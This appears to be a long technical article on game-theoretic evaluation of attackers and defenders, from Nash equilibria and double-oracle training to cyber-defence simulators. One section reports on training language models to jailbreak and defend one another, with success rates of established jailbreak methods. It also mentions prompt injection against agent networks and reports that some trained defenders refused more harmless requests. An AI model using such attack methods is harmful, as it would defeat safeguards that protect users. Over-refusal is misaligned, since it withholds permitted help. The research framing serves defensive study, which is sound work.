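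Fixed opponents don't remove the incentive to enter copies either, because identical copies can get different scores. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random events in the network but not the defender's own random choices. Rice and colleagues found that the scores of two identical copies of a defender could differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 episodes, while only 4.65 points separate first and second place on the leaderboard.

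## What does an equilibrium between attackers and defenders measure?

A weighted average depends on how common each attacker and defender is, which may be unknown. An analyst can instead derive the weights from the results matrix by assuming that both sides know the matrix, want to win, and choose how often to use each of their strategies. The attackers' chance of winning under those choices is called the value of the game.

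### Solving the example matrix

In the example matrix, A1 beats D1 90% of the time and D2 20% of the time, while A2 beats them 30% and 60% of the time. An attacker limited to one method can guarantee at most a 30% chance of winning, by choosing A2. A defender limited to one defence can guarantee only that the attacker wins no more than 60% of the time, by choosing D2. The attacker's chance of winning can fall anywhere between 30% and 60%, depending on which side guesses the other's choice.

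Choosing at random closes this gap. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities, one for each available strategy. If the attacker plays A1 with probability x and A2 otherwise, its chances of winning are

against D1: 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.6x

against D2: 0.2x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 − 0.4x

Playing A1 more often helps against D1 and hurts against D2, so the attacker's worst-case chance is highest when the two chances are equal. This happens at x = 0.3, where both are 0.48.

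The defender can do the same calculation. If it plays D1 with probability y, A1 wins with probability 0.2 + 0.7y and A2 with probability 0.6 − 0.3y. At y = 0.4, both probabilities are again 0.48. The attacker can therefore guarantee a 48% win rate, and the defender can prevent it from getting more. The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing only its own mixture.

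John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, shows that the two guarantees are always equal in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, if each side has a finite number of strategies. For larger matrices, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the mixtures.

When results are additive, neither side needs to mix. The strongest attacker does best against every defender, and the strongest defender does best against every attacker, so the value is the result when those two meet. In the first section's additive matrix, they are A1 and D2, and A1 wins 60% of the time. The "one order, not additive" matrix has the same value because it differs only in A2's chance against D2, and A1 is still the better choice against D2.

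### What the 48% guarantees

An attacker who plays A1 30% of the time wins 48% of its contests on average, whichever defender in the pool it meets. This holds even if the defender knows the 30%, as long as it doesn't know each individual choice in advance. A defender who plays D1 40% of the time holds every attacker in the pool to an average win rate of 48%.

A strategy's exploitability is how far it falls short of this guarantee. A defender that chooses between D1 and D2 by coin toss loses 55% of its contests to A1, so its exploitability is 7 percentage points. A defender that always uses D2 loses 60% of its contests to A2, which makes its exploitability 12 points.

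If we read 48% as a net advantage, defenders are slightly ahead. The plain average had the two sides even, and the split into strengths and traits had attackers slightly ahead.

The guarantee also assumes that neither side can see the other's choice. Of Jain and colleagues' two attacks on language models, the password attack succeeded in 63% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the forged review score succeeded in 0% against Opus and 78% against Gemini. A company that picked one of the two models at random for each session, with Opus 48% of the time, would hold each attack's success rate to 41%. But a company usually knows whether its model is guarding a password or reviewing papers, and so which attack to expect. It could use Gemini for the passwords and Opus for the papers, and attackers would then succeed at most 20% of the time. A later section covers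 contests in which one side moves after seeing the other's choice.

### How common each opponent is

The value does not depend on how often people use each attacker and defender. In the previous section's case where 80% of attackers are A1 and 80% of defenders are D1, attackers win 68% of contests, so the value of 0.48 would badly understate current losses.

The usual argument for using the equilibrium value is that attackers can change their methods. Suppose 80% of attackers use A1. A defender who always uses D2 loses only 28% of its contests, while one who plays the equilibrium mixture loses 48%. If the attackers then notice and all switch to A2, the defender using D2 loses 60%, while the one playing the mixture still loses 48%. Whether this protection is worth the extra 20 percentage points of losses before the switch depends on how quickly attackers can switch and how quickly the defender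 would notice. The equilibrium is a good guide for a defence that will stay in place for years, but not for one that its owner can replace in a day.

### A missing strategy

Suppose we add a third attacker, A3, that wins 70% of the time against both defenders. The attacker can now guarantee a 70% win rate by always using A3, and the defender can still prevent a higher one, so the value rises from 0.48 to 0.70. The plain average rises only from 0.50 to 0.57.

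Adding a weak attacker that wins 40% of the time against both defenders lowers the plain average to 0.47 but leaves the value at 0.48. A new attacker can never lower the value, and it raises the value of this game only if it wins more than 48% of the time against the defender's current mixture. A new defender can never raise the value.

There are good reasons for the value to behave this way. Nobody can shift it by adding weak entrants to the pool, and the jump to 0.70 reflects a real change, since every available defence now loses to A3 most of the time. But before anyone finds A3, the defender believes it can't lose more than 48% of its contests, although that guarantee covers only the attackers in the pool. Researchers try to fill such gaps by training new strategies against the current equilibrium and adding them to the pool, as the next section explains.

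### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues turn the equilibrium into a rating for each entrant, which they call Nash averaging. An attacker's rating is its average result against the defender's equilibrium mixture:

attacker's rating = sum over defenders of (defender's equilibrium share × attacker's chance of winning)

In the example matrix, both attackers are rated 0.48, so A1's lead in the plain averages (0.55 to 0.45) disappears. An attacker that won 20% of the time against each defender would be rated 0.20.

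The equilibrium mixture depends on the scale used to express the results. Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds when players meet one another and raw scores when agents attempt tasks. With log-odds, the attacker in the example would play A1 26% of the time instead of 30%, and its guaranteed chance of winning would fall to about 46%. An organiser who wants a guarantee about wins should therefore calculate the equilibrium from winning chances.

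Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to published scores for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human baseline tied for first place with the best AI agents. They suggest that AI agents had appeared better than people because the collection contains too many games that suit AI agents.

A game can have several equilibria, and the ratings may depend on which one the analyst uses. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible. Only one equilibrium fits this description, because averaging two different equilibria of a zero-sum game gives another equilibrium, and if the two had equal entropy, their average would have more. The rule also avoids favouring one entrant over another when the results give no reason to.

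"Re-evaluating Evaluation" argues for Nash averaging mainly because adding copies of a player doesn't change the ratings. In its example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, and the equilibrium gives each player a third of the weight. If a copy of C is added, C and its copy get a sixth each and all the ratings stay equal. The previous section showed that adding copies can change the order of Elo ratings.

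Adding copies of a strategy never changes the value of a game, for the same reason that it never changes deviation ratings. With Nash averaging, if there is only one equilibrium, the copies share the original's probability and nothing else changes. If there are several, the maximum-entropy rule can favour whichever strategy has more copies. Liu and colleagues' affinity entropy avoids this problem.

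The pool with A3 is an example. The attacker always uses A3, which does equally well against D1 and D2, so the defender can play D1 anywhere from 0% to 71% of the time. Under the maximum-entropy rule, the defender plays D1 50% of the time, which rates A1 at 0.55 and A2 at 0.45. If a second copy of D2 is added, each of the three defenders is played a third of the time. A1 then falls to 0.43 and A2 rises to 0.50, which reverses their order. Balduzzi and colleagues don't mention this exception in their theorem. The exception requires exact ties, which are rare in measured win rates unless many attacks fail every time.

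Nash averages can also jump when a result barely changes. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which player 1 beats player 2, player 2 beats player 3, and player 3 narrowly beats player 1. When player 3 wins 50.5% of its games against player 1, all three have the same rating. If that share falls to 49.5%, player 1 beats both other players, the equilibrium puts all its weight on player 1, and player 2's rating drops by 1.5 log-odds, or about 260 Elo points. Telling 50.5% from 49.5% reliably would take tens of thousands of games, so an organiser could easily publish the wrong ratings by chance.

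Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control of the weights away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer different weights. They call Nash "a harsh master" because of its adversarial perspective.

### Which strategies displace which

In 2019, Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a different approach called alpha-Rank. It models a population of attackers who all use the same method and a population of defenders who all use the same defence. Occasionally a member of one population tries a different strategy. If that strategy does better against the current opponents, it is likely to spread to the whole population. An analyst calculates how much time the populations spend at each pairing in the long run, and ranks strategies by that time.

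A new strategy that gains g in winning chance takes over a population of m members with probability

(1 − e^(−αg)) / (1 − e^(−αmg))

If g is zero, the probability is 1/m. The parameter α (alpha) controls how strongly success affects what spreads. When α is large, improvements almost always take over and changes for the worse almost never do.

In the example matrix, the populations cycle. If all attackers use A1 and all defenders use D1, defenders switch to D2. Attackers respond by switching to A2, defenders go back to D1, and attackers return to A1. With a large α, the populations spend a quarter of their time at each pairing, and attackers win 50% overall. With α at 1 and 50 members in each population, the populations spend 35% of their time at A2 against D2, where defenders have the least to gain by switching, and 18% at A1 against D1. Attackers then win 48.4% overall.

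Unlike a Nash equilibrium, alpha-Rank shows the cycle itself, so a defender using D1 can see that A1 is the likely next threat. It gives a single answer for any finite α, even in games with more than two sides or games that aren't zero-sum. Adding A3 changes the alpha-Rank result about as sharply as it changes the value. With a large α and 50 members in each population, the populations spend 93% of their time at A3 against D2.

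The method doesn't guarantee either side any particular chance of winning, though, and the analyst has to choose α. Adding a copy of a strategy can also change the result. With a large α, a second copy of D1 in the example lowers the attackers' overall win rate from 50% to 48.6%, because defenders leaving D2 then have two ways to reach D1. The method also makes strong assumptions about how each side changes strategy, since real attackers may use several attacks at once and defenders may replace a defence before any attack has beaten it.

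### When defence has a cost

Everything above about the value assumes a zero-sum game. Security is rarely zero-sum, because defences cost money and interrupt work. A game in which the two payoffs don't add up to a constant is called general-sum. It has no single value and may have several equilibria with different payoffs.

Suppose each use of D2 in the example carries a penalty for the defender equal to 0.4 of a defeat. At equilibrium the defender still plays D1 40% of the time and the attacker still wins 48% of the time, but the attacker now plays A1 70% of the time instead of 30%. That mixture no longer guarantees 48%, since a defender who always used D2 despite the penalty could hold the attacker to 32%. If the penalty rises above 0.7, the defender does better using only D1, and the attacker's win rate rises from 48% to 90% by playing A1, even though the attacks themselves have not improved.

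In *CyGym*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) simulate a computer network with penalties of this kind. The attacker earns points for controlling machines. The defender earns points for completed work and loses points for machines the attacker controls and for actions such as scanning. Each strategy is a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions based on what that side can observe. The researchers approximate an equilibrium by solving a small matrix of policies, training a better response for each side, adding both to the matrix and repeating.

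The network was modelled on the targets of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking group. In one version, the attacker also had an exploit unknown to the defender. The table shows the average payoffs when the equilibrium attacker faced three defenders. Under the fixed schedule, the defender scans every 7 days and does a full reset every 30.

| Defender | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
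| Equilibrium policy | 612 | −32 |
| No defence | 954 | −108 |
| Fixed schedule | 780 | −1,500 |

The fixed schedule looks better than no defence by the attacker's payoff, but far worse by the defender's. Subtracting one payoff from the other wouldn't help, because the scales have no natural zero. For example, an attacker that did nothing still earned 240 against the equilibrium defender, probably because 40% of the machines start out under attacker control.

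Lanier and Vorobeychik also varied the value of the defender's work. As that value rose, the defender scanned less often, because scanning delayed work that was now worth more, and its overall payoff still went up. When the payoff penalty for defensive actions was large enough, the defender stopped defending altogether. A high rate of break-ins at equilibrium can therefore mean that defending would reduce the defender's payoff more than the break-ins do.

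These equilibria are approximate because the training method finds a better response, which may not be the best one. The equilibrium attacker did better against the equilibrium defender than a random attacker did (612 to 468), but this check can't rule out a stronger attacker that the training missed.

### How many pairings to simulate

In a simulated game, researchers measure the value of a pair of policies by running them against each other, usually several times because chance affects each run. If results were additive, researchers could measure some pairings and calculate the rest from the scores. When results also depend on the matchup, any unmeasured pairing might change the equilibrium, so the standard approach is to simulate them all. Fourteen policies on each side make 196 pairings, and doubling both sides makes 784.

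The measurements also need to be accurate. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, start from a result by Karl Tuyls and colleagues. If no estimated payoff is wrong by more than τ (tau), an equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true one, meaning neither side can gain more than 2τ by changing its strategy. The bound is 2τ because the estimates could be up to τ too low for the alternative strategy and up to τ too high for the current one.

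Suppose the estimates for the example matrix are all 10 points too close to 50%, so that A1 appears to win 80% of the time against D1 and 30% against D2, and A2 appears to win 40% and 50%. The attacker would then play A1 only 17% of the time, and the defender would play D1 33% of the time. In the true game, the defender could gain 9 points by switching to D1 alone, and the attacker could gain 1 point by switching to A2. Both gains are well below the limit of 20 points. The limit is of little use, though, when attackers' win rates are low. Jain and colleagues' data place each win rate within about 10 points, so the limit is about 20, nearly as high as the largest win rate in their matrix.

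Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter limit by weighting each error by how often the opponent uses the strategy concerned:

defender's possible gain ≤ 2 × the largest, over all defences, of the sum over attackers of (attacker's equilibrium share × size of the payoff error)

Errors about an attack that the equilibrium attacker never uses don't count here, however large they are. They do count towards the attacker's possible gain, which has the same formula with the roles swapped, because the attacker might switch to that attack. Researchers therefore need to simulate every policy against each opponent that appears in the equilibrium, but can skip pairings in which neither policy appears. In a game with 21 policies on each side, they need to simulate 80 of the 441 pairings if each equilibrium mixture contains two policies, and 360 if each contains twelve.

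One sampling method based on this idea trains a model on the pairings already simulated and uses it to predict the others. It then simulates the pairings that matter most to the estimated equilibrium and whose predicted outcomes are least certain. It also picks some pairings at random, by default 15% of the time. Without these random picks, it could miss a decisive attack that the model can't distinguish from a weak one, and the missing-strategy problem would occur even though the attack is in the pool.

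In an artificial version of Blotto, the game of secretly dividing units among fields, the method reached an exploitability of 0.082, where 1 is the full range of payoffs. Choosing pairings at random and filling in the rest with a constant gave 0.293. Simulating every pairing gave 0.045 but took three times as many runs.

Lanier and colleagues then tested their method on two cyber-defence simulators. On CyGym, with six policies per side and 25 of the 36 pairings already measured, the method reached its lowest exploitability after measuring one more pairing. Random selection needed most of the remaining eleven to reach the same level. They plot these results without giving exact values.

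The second simulator is a network of language-model agents. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agents read, and the defender can inspect, reset or isolate an agent. Each side had seven policies, and 36 of the 49 pairings had already been measured. Using only those measurements left an exploitability of 197,000 in the game's own payoff units. Predicting the missing payoffs and simulating one pairing at random cut this to 21,100. Exploitability reached its lowest level after four randomly chosen pairings, or after one chosen by the full method. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the methods that simulated any additional pairings performed almost equally, because luck affected the payoffs more than the choice of policies did.

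The tighter limits held in all 240 runs on artificial games with known payoffs. The tightest was typically 2.3 times the actual exploitability, compared with 11.4 times for the 2τ limit. But calculating these limits requires the true payoffs, which nobody has for a real simulator. A version that uses only simulated payoffs gave limits between 0.52 and 0.94 on average, when the actual exploitability was between 0.02 and 0.06. Lowering the limit to 0.10 would take about 8,080 simulator runs even in the easiest case, which has 80 pairings to cover. Simulating all 441 pairings four times each takes only 1,764.

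On CyGym and the language-model network, exploitability also covers only the six or seven policies on each side. A score of zero would mean that no attacker in the pool could do better, but a newly trained attacker still might.

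## Does training against a population of opponents remove the cycles?

Training against a population of opponents can stop attackers and defenders from cycling through the same strategies as they learn, but it doesn't remove a cycle from the results matrix. If some strategy does well against every opponent, this training may find it, and the cycle then no longer matters. Otherwise, training can at best produce a good mixture of strategies.

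### How self-play goes round in circles

In self-play, a system trains against itself, its past versions or other systems trained alongside it. In the simplest form, each side trains only against the latest version of the other.

Suppose training on the example matrix starts with attacker A1 and defender D1, and the two sides take turns switching to their best response to each other. Although each change improves the result for the side that makes it, the two sides go round the same loop as the populations in alpha-Rank. D2 replaces D1, A2 replaces A1, and then D1 and A1 return in turn.

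Real systems change more gradually, because each training step adjusts a neural network only slightly, but they can cycle for the same reason. Once the attacker abandons an attack, training no longer rewards the defender for being able to stop it, so the defender can lose that skill.

Ratings can hide a cycle. Suppose an organiser rates each new version by how much better it does than its predecessor against the current opponent. The attacker gains 311 Elo points by switching to A2 against D2, and 529 by switching back to A1 against D1. The defender gains 622 and 218 points from its two switches. Each side therefore gains 840 points per lap but ends the lap exactly as strong as it began. (The 840 points are the sum of the four log-odds given earlier, 4.84, converted to the Elo scale.) The switch to A2 that earns the attacker 311 points also lowers its win rate against D1 from 90% to 30%.

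To detect the problem, a developer can save a copy of each version, called a checkpoint, and play every attacker checkpoint against every defender checkpoint. Two laps of the example give this matrix of attackers' win rates:

| | Defender 1 (D1) | Defender 2 (D2) | Defender 3 (D1) | Defender 4 (D2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 (A1) | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Attacker 2 (A2) | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
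| Attacker 3 (A1) | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Attacker 4 (A2) | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

Attackers 2, 3 and 4 each trained against the defender with the same number, and won 60%, 90% and 60% of those contests. A developer who watches only the latest opponents would see only these win rates. If the attackers were improving in general, the win rates would rise down each column. Against Defender 1, they instead go from 90% to 30%, back to 90% and down to 30% again.

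### Playing against the average of past opponents

One remedy is to train against everything the opponent has done so far. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each side treats the opponent's record as a mixed strategy and plays the best response to it. In the example, the attacker uses A1 when the defender has used D1 more than 40% of the time, and the defender uses D1 when the attacker has used A1 less than 30% of the time.

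Suppose the attacker starts with A1 and the defender with D1, both choose simultaneously, and each keeps its current choice if there is a tie. After 100 rounds, the attacker has used A1 34 times and the defender has used D1 32 times. An attacker that picked at random in these proportions would win at least 46% of the time, and a defender that did so would lose at most 50% of the time. The value of the game is 48%, so both are close to equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the proportions in which the two sides have used their strategies always approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games with a finite number of strategies.

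The individual choices still cycle, and the cycles get longer. From round 82 to round 114, the attacker uses only A2 and the defender only D2. A developer who stopped at round 100 and kept only the latest defender would have D2, which loses 60% of its contests against A2. The protection comes from mixing over the whole history of choices, so the developer must either keep the old versions or train a new one to imitate their average.

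### The double-oracle method

Fictitious play gives every past choice equal weight, however bad it was. The double-oracle method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoff Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, calculates the weights instead. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response. The method has three steps:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the matrix for the strategies currently in the pool.
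2. For each side, find the best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, searching all possible strategies and not only the pool.
3. Add any response that the pool doesn't already contain, and start again. If there is nothing to add, stop.

On the example matrix, starting with one strategy per side, the method takes three rounds:

| Pool | Attacker's equilibrium | Defender's equilibrium | Value | Added next |
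|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1; D1 | A1 | D1 | 0.90 | D2 |
| A1; D1, D2 | A1 | D2 | 0.20 | A2 |
| A1, A2; D1, D2 | A1 30% of the time | D1 40% of the time | 0.48 | nothing |

If there are finitely many strategies and every best response is exact, the method must stop, because each round except the last adds a new strategy. When it stops, neither side can improve on its equilibrium mixture by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the two mixtures are an equilibrium of that game.

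The guarantee doesn't cover how long this takes. Zhang and Sandholm prove that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Their bounds depend on which equilibrium or best response the method picks when several are equally good.

The four-cycle is still in the matrix at the end. The double-oracle method handles it by having each side mix its strategies, so neither does better by chasing the other around the cycle. If there were also a defender D3 that held both attackers to 30%, the method would find it, because 30% is better for the defender than 48%, and the value would fall to 0.30. The defender could then use D3 alone and ignore the cycle between the others.

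### When best responses are only approximate

Searching every possible strategy is rarely feasible. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019), which applies the double-oracle method to defending a network, notes that the set of policies is finite but far too large to enumerate. Instead of searching the whole set, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, train each new policy by trial and error against the opponent's current mixture and then add it to the pool. According to Lanier and colleagues, this repeats until neither side's new policy improves on its existing mixture.

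*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) presents fictitious play and the double-oracle method as special cases of PSRO. They differ mainly in the mixture of opponents that each new policy trains against. The double-oracle method uses the equilibrium mixture, while fictitious play uses the average of past policies. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives plain self-play, which brings back the cycles.

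If every trained response comes within ε of the best one, neither side can gain more than ε by changing strategy once the loop stops. But nobody knows ε for a real system, and the loop also stops when training fails to find a better response that exists. In the example, an attacker whose training missed A2 would end the process at the second row of the table. The developer would then deploy D2 and report that attackers win 20% of the time, although A2 beats D2 in 60% of their contests.

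### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system that DeepMind described in 2019, is the best-known example of training against a population. Its developers kept a league of saved agents and trained three kinds of new ones. Main agents, meant to become strong players, trained against themselves and past members of the league, and more often against the opponents that were hardest for them to beat. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league. An exploiter had to expose a weakness for the main agents to fix, but it didn't have to be a good player in general.

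The developers also tested the design with parts removed and found that the main agents were stronger when the league included exploiters. But the league did not become transitive, as the AlphaStar agents in the spinning-top study still formed large clusters without a clear order.

### Programs that evolve by fighting each other

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured how facing more past opponents affects cycles in Core War, a CodeClash game in which the competing programs are called warriors. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the warriors, and in each round an evolutionary search kept the most successful variants and produced a new champion to beat the earlier ones. The new warrior fought only the previous champion when the history length was one, and all its predecessors at once when it was the full ten.

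Three-way cycles can occur among the champions because warriors have no separate attacking and defending roles. Lengthening the history from one round to ten reduced the total number of these cycles by 77%.

A fall of this kind results partly from the method itself. If every champion beat all its predecessors one-on-one, there could be no cycles, because the champions' order of appearance would also be their ranking. The 77% fall is good evidence that the search worked as designed, but weaker evidence that the later warriors are stronger against opponents they were not trained against.

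Kumar and colleagues separately tested the warriors' general capability against 317 warriors written by people. Over 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior, the share of the 317 that a champion beat or tied rose from round to round. This happened at every history length, including a length of one, where cycles were most common. The warriors were therefore becoming more generally capable even while their champions cycled, so counting cycles among training partners can't replace testing against outside opponents.

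The benefit of changing opponents is clearer than the absence of cycles. In another experiment, the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones and stopped after one round. Together these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but each beat or tied only 27.9% on average. One warrior from the longer runs, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80%. Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed just as varied. This convergence would fit a game with all-round strategies like D3, but it was weak and visible only across many runs.

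### Language models trained as attackers and defenders

Researchers have also trained language models to jailbreak each other and resist jailbreaks. Self-RedTeam (2025) uses one model in both roles in a zero-sum game, where whatever one role gains, the other loses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which uses separate attacker and defender models that learn at the same time. The attacker rewords a request without changing its meaning, and the defender should help if the request is harmless and offer safe information instead if it is harmful. The attacker succeeds when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. Paulus and colleagues avoid a zero-sum game because it would also reward the attacker for making the defender produce gibberish.

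They then tested the defenders against PAIR, TAP and GCG, three established jailbreak methods not used in AdvGame's training. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts, but GCG does not. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The last column shows results for AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts per request.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
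| Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame's defender resisted PAIR and TAP well, even though it had never trained against them. Against GCG, it did no better than Self-RedTeam's defender. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so the defender never saw unreadable strings like GCG's in training. Paulus and colleagues say they designed the defence for readable attacks.

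The two trained Qwen models also show a rank reversal. PAIR was more successful than GCG against the Self-RedTeam model (37.2% to 23.4%), but GCG was more successful than PAIR against the AdvGame model (25.3% to 7.2%). The percentages are consistent with 320 requests for each pairing of attack and model. If that is right, the two gaps, measured in log-odds, add up to 2.1 with a standard error of about 0.3, and both gaps are too large to attribute to chance. Training made both defenders safer than the original model but left them with different weaknesses, which a single attack success rate would hide.

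To test how much of the improvement came from having an opponent that learns, Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to produce prompts in the right format, not to get better at jailbreaking. The table compares the resulting Qwen defender with the normally trained one on three fixed collections of attack prompts.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
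| Trained against the fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Trained against the learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Most of the gain came without a learning attacker. Adding one halved the remaining successful attacks on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench.

Some of the added safety also came from the defenders refusing more requests. On WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones, the Llama defender's compliance rate fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while the Qwen defender's fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

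*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker and defender in turn, switching every ten steps. The attacker gets a head start. Without one, the defender dominates, because stopping weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. The researchers tested their Qwen defender on fixed collections of prompts, including many it hadn't seen in training, but these prompts can't adapt to the defender as PAIR does.

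| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| Trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

The stronger attacker produced a better defender on all four collections, but only slightly better on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the gain on DAN was small because their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches during training, so the defender saw little variety. Two techniques meant to keep the attacker's output varied did not solve the problem. These results can't be compared directly with AdvGame's, since the two teams got different scores for the same original model (18.8% and 31.6% on HarmBench).

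The attackers transferred better. One 14-billion-parameter attacker, trained against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns, succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 and on 82.0% to 88.5% against three models it had not faced in training. These results are closer to a single scale of attacking strength than to narrow specialisation.

None of the three methods trains against a stored pool of past opponents, so their results don't show whether training against a longer history would reduce cycling in language models. AdvGame does use a short history, since it generates its training prompts and answers from a running average of each model's recent weights. Without that averaging, attacks on the Qwen defender succeeded on 49.5% of WildJailbreak prompts instead of 8.5%. Paulus and colleagues think the models otherwise overfit to recent changes. Playing saved attackers against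 saved defenders would show whether the models had also become worse against earlier opponents.

### Simulated network defence

In cyber defence, researchers have used the double-oracle method itself. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, extend their earlier work on the CyGym simulator to networks of up to 10,000 devices. Training a best response becomes very slow when a policy has to evaluate every device at every step. Their system, MetaDOAR, learns to score the devices and lets the policy act only on the few with the highest scores. With the paper's settings, the policy acts on one device in a network of 10 and four in a network of 10,000.

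They prove a limit on what this shortcut can cost:

loss from ignoring devices ≤ largest loss at any single step / (1 − γ)

γ (gamma) sets how much future rewards count. The experiments used 0.99, so the limit is 100 times the largest single-step loss. The proof also assumes that the policy always picks the best action among the devices it may use, which a trained network only approximates.

With 1,000 devices, MetaDOAR reached an average payoff of 0.14 per device, compared with 0.07 for the same method without the shortcut. With 10,000 devices, the figures were 0.010 and 0.006. Each result comes from only two training runs. More importantly, the payoff is averaged over the attacker and the defender, so a higher figure doesn't mean a better defence. Lanier and Vorobeychik define the contest as a zero-sum game, in which the two payoffs would cancel and the average would always be zero. The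 positive averages suggest that the payoffs used in the experiments were not zero-sum.

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, address the weakest part of the method, the search for best responses. They add rewards that guide the agents and speed up training, and they use several training methods to generate responses in each round, since one may find a strong attack that another misses.

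*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster by one of the same researchers, reports results for the approach with several training methods. It measures the defender's exploitability by how much an attacker gains from switching from its current methods to a newly trained response. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in the simulator from the second CAGE Challenge, and from 0.0194 to 0.0036 in another simulator, PrimAITE.

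True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current methods and lose nothing. The −12.50 means the new attacker did worse than the ones it was supposed to improve on. Miles treats this as the desired outcome, and the defender may have become very hard to beat. But poor attacker training could produce the same figure, and only testing the defender against a stronger attacker could show which happened.

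## What happens to the result when one side adapts to the other?

A results matrix shows how each attacker does against each defender, but not which side chose first. The same matrix can favour attackers or defenders, depending on which side sees the other's choice before making its own.

### Who commits first

If the defender in the example matrix has to commit to one defence and attackers can find out which, its best choice is D2, which loses 60% of the time (from the section on equilibrium).

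Now suppose the attacker has to commit to one attack, and the defender can find out which. The attacker's best choice is A2, which wins 30% of the time. With the same four systems, attackers are ahead in the first case and defenders in the second. The equilibrium value of 48% lies between the two results because it applies when neither side sees the other's choice.

Which side commits first matters less in the first section's other matrices. In the additive matrix and the non-additive one with a single order, attackers win 60% of the time either way. In the matrix with a rank reversal but no cycle, attackers win 80% of the time if the defender commits first and 60% if the attacker does, so they are ahead in both cases.

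If there are no exact ties, the order of moves can change which side is ahead only when the results contain a cycle. For the lead to change, every defender must lose to some attacker and every attacker must lose to some defender. A chain can therefore start at any entrant and keep moving to an opponent that beats the current one. Because the pool is finite, the chain must eventually return to an earlier entrant, which completes a cycle. A cycle doesn't guarantee that the order matters, since the pool may also contain an attacker that beats every defender.

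### Why security researchers let the attacker move last

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard to AI and judges a defence by its results against the strongest attacker, who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. By this standard, the attack success rate is 90% against D1 and 60% against D2, the highest number in each column of the example matrix.

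The main argument for this standard is that a defence usually stays in place while attackers study it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites its attacks to suit each defence, applies this argument to detectors of malicious text. A developer can train a detector on the benchmark's attacks, but the benchmark then searches again for attacks that still get through. Stopping a weak attacker also doesn't show that a defence is strong.

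The worst case can overstate everyday losses, because many attackers don't adapt. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors they defeated can still block unsophisticated attacks. An organisation forecasting next month's break-ins needs the weighted average from an earlier section, while one deciding whether to trust a model with its customers' bank details has more reason to use the worst case.

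### Programs trained to beat KataGo

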